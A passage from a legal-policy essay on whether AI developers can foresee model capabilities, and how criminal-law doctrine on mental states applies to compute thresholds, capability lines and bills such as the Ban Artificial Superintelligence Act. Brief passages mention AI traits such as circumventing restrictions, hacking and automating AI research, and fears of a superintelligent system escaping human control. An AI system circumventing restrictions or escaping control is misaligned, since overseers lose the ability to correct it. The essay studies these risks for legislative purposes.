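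The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The statute named no mental state, but the Court refused to infer that none was required. It reasoned that people who handle grenades or narcotics should expect strict regulation and must find out the rules at their own risk. It saw gun owners differently because Americans had long owned guns lawfully and about half of homes contained one. The severe penalty also counted against strict liability, since the early public-welfare offences mostly carried fines or short jail terms.

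In one example, the Court doubted that Congress, by saying nothing, would mean to imprison a car owner whose exhaust emissions had risen above the legal limit between inspections without the owner knowing. During a training run, a model's score can rise above a capability line between two checkpoint tests in much the same way.

Whether a training run is more like a grenade or a gun depends on who is training. Companies that can afford a billion-dollar run start it deliberately and have published their own warnings about dangerous capabilities, so they, like a grenade owner, should expect regulation. A university group that adapts a small public model to summarise court records is closer to the gun owner. If a statute covered both without naming a mental state, courts would probably read one in, as the Supreme Court did in *Staples*.

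A legislature could deal with much of this by combining a compute threshold with a capability line. The prosecution would have to prove that the company knew it was using more than 10^26 operations, but not that it knew anything about the score. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that different elements of one offence can require different mental states. In an older narcotics case, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew he was selling drugs, but not that he knew the statute covered them. Similarly, a company that knowingly begins one of the largest training runs in the world has reason to check what rules apply. But a smaller model could cross the line without anyone committing the offence.

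*Staples* is about how to read a criminal statute that doesn't mention a mental element. The Court said that Congress could still remove that element expressly, so a bill that stated "whether or not the person could have foreseen the score" would avoid the presumption that one is required. The bill's supporters would still have to defend it as fair.

### The drink-driving limit

Drink-driving law offers the best precedent for punishing people who cross a legal limit without being able to tell that they have. California had long banned driving under the influence of alcohol, but a driver could escape conviction by raising a doubt about how badly the alcohol had affected him. In 1981 the legislature made it a separate offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% or more. Police arrested Richard Burg the following year, and a test 50 minutes later showed a level of 0.23%.

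In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), Burg argued that the new offence gave no fair notice, because nobody can feel the difference between a blood alcohol level of 0.09% and one of 0.10%. The California Supreme Court agreed that this was probably true but unanimously upheld the law. It said his complaint was that the law was "void for preciseness". The court reasoned that fair notice did not require drivers to know their exact level, because anyone who had drunk a substantial amount had been warned and could stop drinking or not drive.

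The court also pointed out that drivers could estimate their blood alcohol level. The state's free handbook contained a chart, and a later edition warned that a person weighing 160 pounds could reach 0.10% after three or four drinks in an hour. Drivers using the chart might still misjudge their level, but the court quoted an older ruling that people's fate under the law often depends on "estimating rightly".

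The parallel with AI is fairly close. A developer chooses how much compute to use, much as a driver chooses how much to drink. The model's score corresponds to blood alcohol, and a scaling law is roughly equivalent to the handbook's chart. A company that forecasts a score of 30 is like someone who has had half a beer. One that forecasts 73 is like the driver wondering about a last sip, with whom the judges found it "difficult to sympathize". So the offence isn't unfair merely because a developer can't know its model's exact score in advance.

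### How far away is far enough?

The comparison with drunk driving is weaker on the size of a safe margin. A driver can be certain of staying under the limit by not drinking, but a developer can be certain of staying below the line only by not training a capable model at all. The table shows the highest score a company could forecast while keeping its chance of reaching 75 at or below 5% or 1%, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve.

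| Typical error in the forecast | Highest forecast for a 5% chance | Highest forecast for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 66 | 63 |
| 10 points | 58 | 51 |
| 20 points | 42 | 28 |

Requiring a company to stay clear of the line is reasonable if its forecast error is five points. But if the error is 20 points, a company whose current model scores 50 would have to aim for a worse model to get the risk of crossing down to 5%. The company could reduce the error by testing checkpoints and making smaller changes between models, so it partly controls the margin it needs. But it also has to know how large its error is, and a company with few past forecasts may not.

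The order of events also differs. A driver already has the alcohol in his blood when he decides whether to drive, so he can take a breath test first, or take a taxi if he is unsure. If the offence is starting a training run, the developer has to decide before there is anything to test. The comparison works better if the offence is making the model, because the developer can test checkpoints during training much as a driver can take a breath test, and it works best if the offence is possessing the model.

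California also had much better evidence for where it set its limit. The California Supreme Court cited research showing that everyone is significantly impaired at 0.10%, and that impairment can begin at 0.05% or below. Nobody has comparable evidence that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 75 on a hacking test. Testers do not even agree on how to measure some abilities, as GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons showed.

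California also had trouble with measurement. The offence was driving with 0.10% blood alcohol, but a later test was only evidence of that level, and the driver could challenge it. *Driving With 0.10% Blood Alcohol* (Donnellan, 1982) proposed redefining the offence by the level at the time of the test, because the level while driving was hard to prove. The invented AI offence already works like this, since it forbids a score rather than an underlying ability. That makes the offence easier to prove but also makes guilt depend partly on luck. A model that succeeds at 70% of such networks in the long run has about a 16% chance of scoring 75 or more on a test of 100.

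If the law instead forbade an underlying success rate of 75%, a single score of 78 would, taken alone, suggest only about a three-in-four chance that the true rate was over the line. That falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A score of 780 on a test of 1,000 networks would raise the chance to about 99%, so the agency could remove most of this luck by running a longer test.

*Burg* also left open whether a defendant could escape liability by showing that he had not knowingly drunk alcohol, for example because someone had spiked his drink. A developer could be in a similar position if it built on another company's model and the supplier had concealed that the model had been trained in network attacks. Even a strict offence should probably allow a defence in such a case.

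### Clear lines and predictable results

Burg conflated two questions that lawmakers need to keep separate: whether people can tell from the law where the line is, and whether a particular person can tell beforehand which side of it they will end up on.

| Rule | Is the line clear? | Can people tell beforehand which side they will be on? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving above 100 km/h | Yes | Yes, from the speedometer |
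| Training with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, by calculation |
| Driving with 0.10% blood alcohol | Yes | Usually, except near the limit |
| Training a model that scores 75 on a published test | Yes | Only within a margin that may be wide |
| Charging an "unreasonable" price | No | They know the price, but not whether it is lawful |
| Training a "dangerously capable" model | No | No |

The constitutional rule against vague criminal laws is mainly about the first question. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law. The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for certain offenders caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The part struck down counted a crime as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the earlier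 crime and estimate how dangerous it would be. The Court objected that judges didn't know how to measure the risk, or how much risk was enough. It had tried and failed to settle the meaning in four earlier cases.

A ban on "dangerously capable" models would have both of these defects. A court might strike it down even though it would plainly cover some models. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that it once struck down a ban on unreasonable grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable. The invented offence avoids both defects by naming a test and a score, so it is unlikely to be void for vagueness.

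The Court in *Johnson* distinguished laws about the risk that a person's actual conduct created on a particular occasion, so the decision does not threaten them. Most recklessness offences are of this kind. An offence based on the risk from one company's actual model would therefore be less open to challenge than one based on what models "of that kind" ordinarily do.

A published test is clear only if it stays the same. Suppose a company starts training in March, and in June the agency gives its test software better tools that add 15 points to every model's score. A company that carefully aimed for 62 could then be guilty because the agency changed the test. The law should fix the test, including its software, before training starts, and apply later versions only to later runs.

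European human rights law holds professionals to a higher standard than ordinary people. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a supermarket manager who had sold vitamin C, surgical alcohol and other products. If these products counted as medicines, only pharmacists could legally sell them in France. A French court fined him 10,000 francs. He complained that the definition of a medicine was too vague, and French appeal courts had disagreed about whether several of the products met it.

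The European court unanimously rejected his complaint. It held that the grey areas left by general definitions are permissible if the law is clear in the large majority of cases. France's highest criminal court had also taken a consistent position since at least 1957. The European court added that people in business can be expected to take legal advice and "special care in assessing the risks" of their work.

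That principle gives a prosecutor a good argument that AI companies should employ forecasters as well as lawyers. But Cantoni's lawyer could have warned him from past judgments that he risked prosecution, whereas no lawyer can work out from a statute what an untrained model will score. *Cantoni* also didn't involve strict liability. The French offence required him to have acted "knowingly", and a first offence carried only a fine. The case supports demanding a high standard of care from developers, but it doesn't show that a developer who met that standard could fairly go to prison.

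### Proving danger, or forbidding what is usually dangerous

In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), the philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes two ways of making dangerous conduct a crime. An offence of concrete endangerment requires proof that the defendant created the relevant danger. An offence of abstract endangerment forbids a type of conduct because it is typically dangerous, and the prosecution need not prove any danger in the particular case. Dangerous driving is a concrete offence, while speeding is an abstract one, because a driver who breaks the limit on an empty motorway is guilty even if nobody was at risk.

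A compute threshold is plainly abstract, because a company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a weather model breaks the rule even if the model can't attack anything. A capability line is more concrete, because the prosecution must prove that the particular model has the ability the legislature fears. It is not purely concrete, however, because the offence also covers a model that its developer locks away unused. Proof of a dangerous ability is closer to proof of danger than a count of operations is, but it still falls short of proving an actual threat.

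Strict liability matters much more for the capability line than for a compute threshold, where it would hardly change the outcome because a developer almost always knows how many operations it is using. The capability offence is better targeted, but a developer could be convicted even though it may have been unable to discover in time that its model had the capability.

The two types also need different justifications. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous gives a direct reason to consider making it a crime. Preventing harm efficiently is only a reason to regulate, and punishing a breach as a crime needs further justification. A government can therefore justify a compute threshold by showing that it prevents harm, even though it catches some harmless models. To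 imprison someone for exceeding the threshold, the government would also need to explain why the breach is a serious wrong. Knowingly ignoring a sensible safety rule might well be a serious wrong, but accidentally crossing a capability line is harder to describe that way, even though the resulting model is more dangerous.

### Who should bear the bad luck?

Suppose a hundred companies each forecast a score of 60 with a typical error of 10 points. They all use the best available methods and take the same precautions, but about seven cross the line. Strict liability would punish only those seven, although nobody could have told them apart from the other 93 when training started.

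The criminal law already lets luck affect punishment. A dangerous driver who kills someone usually gets a longer sentence than one who happens to hit nobody, and a murderer gets a longer sentence than someone who aimed just as carefully and missed. But everyone in those cases has done something wrong, and luck affects only how severely they are punished. Under a strict training offence, luck could determine whether a blameless person commits a crime at all.

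The best argument for strict liability is that somebody has to bear the risk, and the developer is best placed to reduce it. A hospital whose network a model might attack has no say in the size of the training run, but the developer can choose a smaller run, test more often, or stop early. In *Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment that the accused in strict liability cases can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect.

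If the fine for crossing the line is $1 billion, a 6.7% chance of crossing costs the company about $67 million on average. Suppose better forecasting would cut its typical error from 10 points to five, with the forecast still at 60. The chance of crossing would fall to 0.1%, and the average cost to about $1 million. The company therefore has a reason to spend up to about $65 million on better forecasts, and no court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have spent. It also gains nothing by avoiding tests during training, because it would be liable even if it didn't know the model would cross the line.

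The threat of prison gives people a much stronger reason to stay away from the line, and some of the models they give up will be useful. A research director who won't accept more than a 1% chance of prison, and whose forecasts are typically off by 10 points, will refuse any run forecast to score above 51. Models that would have scored between 52 and 74 are lawful, but she won't build them. If hacking ability rises along with ordinary programming ability, many of those models could have helped people write and repair software. If a legislature wants such a wide margin because the harm might be enormous, it would be more honest to set the line lower and argue openly that the protection is worth losing useful models.

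Strict liability also gives a company that discovers a score of 78 a strong reason to hide the result, because it is already guilty. This is when the authorities most need to hear about it. The law could give companies a few days to report the score, secure the weights and delete them before liability begins. Careful companies would then have little to fear from an unlucky run. But the offence would in effect become one of possession, with the same loss of prevention.

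## What do actual and proposed laws require a developer to foresee?

Most AI laws in force require a developer to foresee only how much compute it will use or what it is building a model to do, both of which it can know before training starts. Two American bills have proposed requiring more foresight. Early versions of California's SB 1047 let a developer certify before training that its model would lack hazardous abilities, and the governor vetoed a later version in 2024. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, would ban systems based on their capabilities, and reckless violations could lead to prison.

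### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both versions went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and they are unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar has also suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress, aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI.

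The Sanders bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

A developer would find it hard to forecast whether a model will meet the first definition. Suppose a court settled on a list of 100 domains, and a company's latest model beats the average adult in 45 of them. If each new model adds about ten, the next one will cross the line. But if the comparison is with leading experts, the same model might win in only 20 domains, and the company could expect to stay below the line for several generations. The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether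 a system could disempower humanity, and testers would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

The bill's sponsors have already changed its capability threshold once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill's introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance. A model that only equalled human performance would have been illegal under the first wording and might be legal under the second. The summary's wording on easy modification would require a developer to foresee what other people could add to its model as well as what its own training would produce.

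Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the scale of harm they fear, but an AI developer, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, may not know in advance how dangerous the result will be.

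The bill would also bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system that used at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, so a company planning a long training run would need to know which year's figure applied. Apart from that, a developer would only need to calculate the number of operations to know whether the rule covered a system.

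### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The ban extends to systems that are not yet superintelligent. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers, and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and even internal use would count as deployment.

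The words "could lead to" reduce how much foresight prosecutors would have to prove. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model will have some trait the bill doesn't list, and a 5% chance that this trait would eventually lead to superintelligence. The chance of superintelligence by this route is only 1%. But if a 5% chance is enough for the trait to count as one that "could" lead to superintelligence, the risk the company has to justify is 20%. For the six traits the bill does list, a court might not consider whether they could lead to superintelligence, because the legislature would already have decided that they could.

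A company that had never suspected a listed trait would have a defence to the prison sentence, because it would not have been reckless. This defence would be harder to use for a model the company already had, because the ban covers possession. If the company tested its finished model and found a listed trait, it would be in breach from then on, however surprising the result. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expect this to happen to some companies.

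The bill's sponsors argue that Congress has to act early because waiting could be fatal. They say companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in "a technology that nobody can fully predict or control", and they see that unpredictability as a reason to stop well short of the danger. Developers would cite the same unpredictability to argue that they could not have known what they were making. If the sponsors are right that a superintelligent system could escape human control, a law that applied only once the system existed would come too late. Banning precursors is the natural way to build in a safety margin. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill for similar reasons.

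Schlangen objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. He also points out that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines the term, which refers to AI repeatedly building better AI. The criminal penalties, he adds, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. His most serious objection is that the bill may already cover today's models. The sponsors said when introducing it that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the leading laboratories already have systems with two of the six traits.

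In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) discusses the version announced on 3 September. He supports creating an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country because of how much research that country would give up. This objection would apply even if developers could predict capabilities perfectly.

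Schlangen's first objection applies to every law against creating a danger, including the drink-driving limit, so it is weak on its own. His argument about existing models is stronger, but it relies on a press release, whereas a court would start with the text of the bill. Whether a current model can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research is partly a factual question, and there is recent, unusually good evidence about one company.

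### Has AI "greatly accelerated" research at Anthropic?

Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

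*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The table applies that share to each estimate to show roughly how fast progress would be, relative to the old pace, with AI's contribution alone.

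| Estimate | Overall pace of progress | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 times | 1.08 times |
| Including other laboratories' models | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Highest | 2.9 times | 2.5 times |

Most people would call 2.5 times a great acceleration, but not 1.08 times. Whether the main estimate of 1.7 times qualifies is debatable. At that rate, a year's work would take about seven months, which is a large change for a company but perhaps not for a legislature worried about a runaway process. A court couldn't settle this with better data alone, because the bill, as quoted, puts no number on "greatly".

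Schlangen argues that the sponsors don't need the word, because a system that can "automate" research is covered no matter how much it speeds up the work. That is true if automating any part of the work is enough. But the trait is automating "the process" of research, which more naturally means that the system can do most of it without people. METR's findings help Anthropic on that reading, because human researchers still controlled the work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

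Prosecutors would also have to connect the acceleration to a particular model. METR measured a company's progress over a year, during which its staff used several models and improved their own methods. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those estimates concern one model, but they come from informal polls, and a twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company unless much of the work still depends on something other than individual productivity.

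The findings are difficult for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. A criminal court could demand the redacted evidence, but much of it would still be ambiguous.

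Even people with access to that evidence have not settled whether particular finished models crossed a threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgement nearly four months after that date. A plausible crossing might justify extra safeguards, but a prosecutor would need to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

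Few people had foreseen the acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A developer prosecuted for a run that began in late 2025 could cite those expectations as evidence that well-informed outsiders had also guessed too low. The defence would be much weaker for a run that began after METR published its assessment. A company that has read that AI nearly doubled a rival's pace, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, can hardly deny knowing that its next model might have this trait.

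### California's certificate

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as such models. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for later changes to the model. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create mass-casualty weapons and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

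A developer that made this determination would be exempt from most of the bill's other duties, but it had to send the state a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury. An honest mistake was not a breach if the developer reported it within 30 days of discovering it and stopped operating the model until it had dealt with the problem. The early bill could therefore punish a developer for swearing to a forecast it did not believe, but not for failing to foresee a capability.

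Software developers and investors objected that nobody could honestly sign such a certificate before the model existed. The objection was largely right for a model more capable than any before it. The developer had to rule out real-world damage, which is harder to predict than a test score, and allow for modifications that others might invent later. Its staff might also have gone to prison over the certificate if a prosecutor doubted their sincerity.

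But the objection was too broad. Suppose a model became dangerous at a score of 75 on a hacking test. A company that forecast a score of 30, with a typical error of 10 points, could reasonably rule out reaching that level. A company that forecast 60 with the same error could not, because its model would have a 7% chance of reaching 75. The certificate was also optional, and its effect was to exempt clearly weaker models from some of the early bill's duties. A developer that couldn't sign it could still train its model, but had to secure it, be able to shut it down and follow a safety plan.

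The bill offered an easier way to qualify. A developer could rely on its model doing worse than an already exempt model on every relevant benchmark, as long as it was no more capable in general. But the developer would have to get several forecasts right at once, and a slightly weaker model could easily be stronger on one test. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on average but did worse in four exam subjects.

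Legislators removed the exemption during the summer of 2024. In August they also removed the perjury provision and changed the developer's main duty to taking "reasonable care". The final bill still required a safety plan and security measures before training. But the developer would not have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm until it was about to release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so it could measure most of what it would previously have had to predict.

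Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, by which time it no longer included the certificate. He objected that its compute and cost thresholds limited it to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and it requires the largest of them to publish how they assess whether their models could pose catastrophic risks. The penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation. To know whether the law applies, a developer only has to foresee how much compute it will use.

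### Notice under the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer applying this definition before training would have to forecast its competitors' models as well as its own. Article 51 instead presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

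Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the presumption, the developer usually needs to know only how much compute the training uses. The Act's preamble justifies advance notice on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate their computing resources beforehand.

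Two hypothetical companies can tell when to notify the Commission from the number of operations they plan to use, without predicting what their models will be able to do. The first approves a plan on 1 February to use 2 × 10^25 operations and starts training on 1 March. It knows on 1 February that it will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by mid-February. The second plans to use 0.9 × 10^25 operations, then decides in May to add 0.2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Its two weeks to notify start when it makes that decision.

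The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The capability definition therefore still matters, but mostly once there is evidence about the model.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Breaking them is not a crime, but the Commission can fine a developer that does so intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Crossing the threshold is lawful but brings further duties, such as testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

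### The case for and against compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute is easy to measure, a company can estimate it before training, outsiders can partly verify it, and it generally rises with capability. They recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, but not using it alone to decide which models are dangerous. The Act broadly follows that approach by using a count of operations to trigger testing.

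*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and more compute at the time of use can all make a model more capable without much more training compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 training operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in two years, far below the European threshold.

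AI capabilities have already improved without matching increases in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the best attainable maths score for models of one fixed size rose by tens of points as methods improved. At Anthropic, METR found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute.

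Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require an annual review of its own. But a lower threshold would cover more universities and small companies whose models are harmless, and an efficient new method could still produce a dangerous model below it. The criticism is therefore strongest against using compute as the only test of danger. It matters less when crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation, because testing a harmless model does much less harm than imprisoning its developer.

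Both sides agree that a developer can tell in advance from a compute threshold whether a duty applies to it, and that the number of operations is becoming a worse guide to which models the duty should cover. A legislature has to decide which of these matters more, and fair warning matters more for a criminal offence than for a duty to report.

### Offences that turn on purpose

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating images of child sexual abuse. The offence does not require anyone to forecast what the tool will be able to do. The tool must be "made or adapted" for that use, so a company that trains a general image model is not guilty merely because someone could misuse it. Someone who trains that model further on abuse images has adapted it for the forbidden use, and knows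 this because they chose the training data.

The offence therefore avoids nearly all the problems of prediction, because it doesn't matter whether the person could forecast how realistic the images would be. The same approach would work for a model that someone deliberately trained to attack hospitals. Supporters of a capability line worry most about a company that wanted a better programming assistant and produced a model that was also good at hacking, and this approach would not cover that company.

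The law on such images also made it illegal for developers and child-protection groups to test whether a model would produce them, because a successful test would create an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers run these tests. Any law that bans possession of a dangerous capability could need a similar exception, or companies would have a legal reason not to test for that capability.

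SB 1493, a bill introduced in Tennessee for the 2026 session, would make it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to, among other things, encourage suicide, give emotional support through open-ended conversations, or act as a companion. As introduced, the offence would be a Class A felony, the state's most serious class below first-degree murder, with a sentence of at least 15 years.

Knowledge would be easier to prove here than for a hacking score, because chatbots already provide emotional support every day and a developer of a new one can be practically certain that it will too. The bill's main difficulty is its breadth. The word "to" in "train artificial intelligence to" suggests that the developer must aim for the behaviour, in which case a maker of general assistants could escape liability. If awareness were enough, almost every maker of a capable chatbot could be guilty, because the behaviour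 is so ordinary that they would foresee it.

### What each design costs

Some bills rely on tests of finished systems rather than on prediction. Under S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, a federal programme would run tests (including "blind model evaluations"), give each developer a formal report of the risks, and recommend ways to contain them (congress.wiki). The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. Developers would need to predict very little, but a dangerous model would already exist before anyone tested it.

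A law could also require a developer to record a capability forecast before any training run above a compute threshold. The forecast would give the probability that the model will reach each of several named levels, along with the developer's method and margin of error. The developer would file it with a regulator, update it when the training recipe changed, and add checkpoint results. It would be a crime to fail to file, or to file a probability the company did not believe. On the day it starts training, the company fully controls whether it does either.

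| Design and example | What the developer must foresee, and when | State of mind | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capabilities and precursors (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in committee) | That the system has or will have a listed trait, from development to deployment | Recklessness for the prison penalties | Unclear limits, which may cover existing models |
| Certificate before training (early SB 1047, later amended and vetoed) | That the model will lack hazardous capabilities, before training | Honest belief, with perjury for lying | Developers of the most capable models could rarely sign |
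| Compute notice (EU AI Act, in force) | The number of operations, once planned | Intention or negligence, for fines | Misses efficient models and covers harmless ones |
| Ban on purpose-built tools (UK Crime and Policing Act, passed in 2026) | What the tool is for, when making or adapting it | Turns on the tool's purpose | Misses dangerous by-products of general training |
| Ban on knowingly training certain behaviour (Tennessee SB 1493, introduced) | That the AI will behave in the forbidden way, during training | Knowledge | Covers much ordinary use of chatbots |
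| Testing of finished systems (S. 2938, introduced) | Almost nothing before training | None about the capability | The model exists before anyone tests it |
| Recorded forecast (hypothetical) | The company's own estimate and margin of error, before and during training | Knowledge that the filing is missing or false | Does not by itself stop a dangerous run |

Recorded forecasts would remove much of the advantage companies gain by not looking, and over time they would show how large each company's errors usually are. Courts and most companies' own managers currently lack that information. Such forecasts would also have helped with the subject METR examined, since nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much acceleration the company expected when it started its recent runs.

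Companies might try to protect themselves by filing vague forecasts. If a company believes there is a 10% chance that a model will cross a line but always writes 50%, no outcome will make its forecast look badly wrong. A regulator could discourage this by using the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model crosses the line and 0 if it doesn't. If one model in ten crossed the line, forecasts of 10% would average 0.09, while forecasts of 50% would always score 0.25, which is worse. But a company that trains three large models a year would need many years to build a meaningful record.

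Prosecutors could also use an honest forecast as evidence of recklessness, which would tempt companies to file low forecasts. A legislature could bar the use of a good-faith forecast against the company that filed it. That would make forecasts more truthful but remove the best evidence of what managers knew. The legislature would also have to keep the filings confidential, because details of a planned training recipe could help competitors, as McCandlish fears.

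The duty to forecast does not restrict which models a company may train. A company could record a 40% chance that its model will be able to take over most networks, file the form on time and lawfully start training the same day. To prevent that, the legislature would have to set a maximum probability, for example 5%, and forbid any training run with a forecast above it. Developers would then know before training whether they were allowed to begin. But the rule would depend on estimates made by the companies that most want to go ahead, so the regulator would need the staff and data to challenge those estimates.
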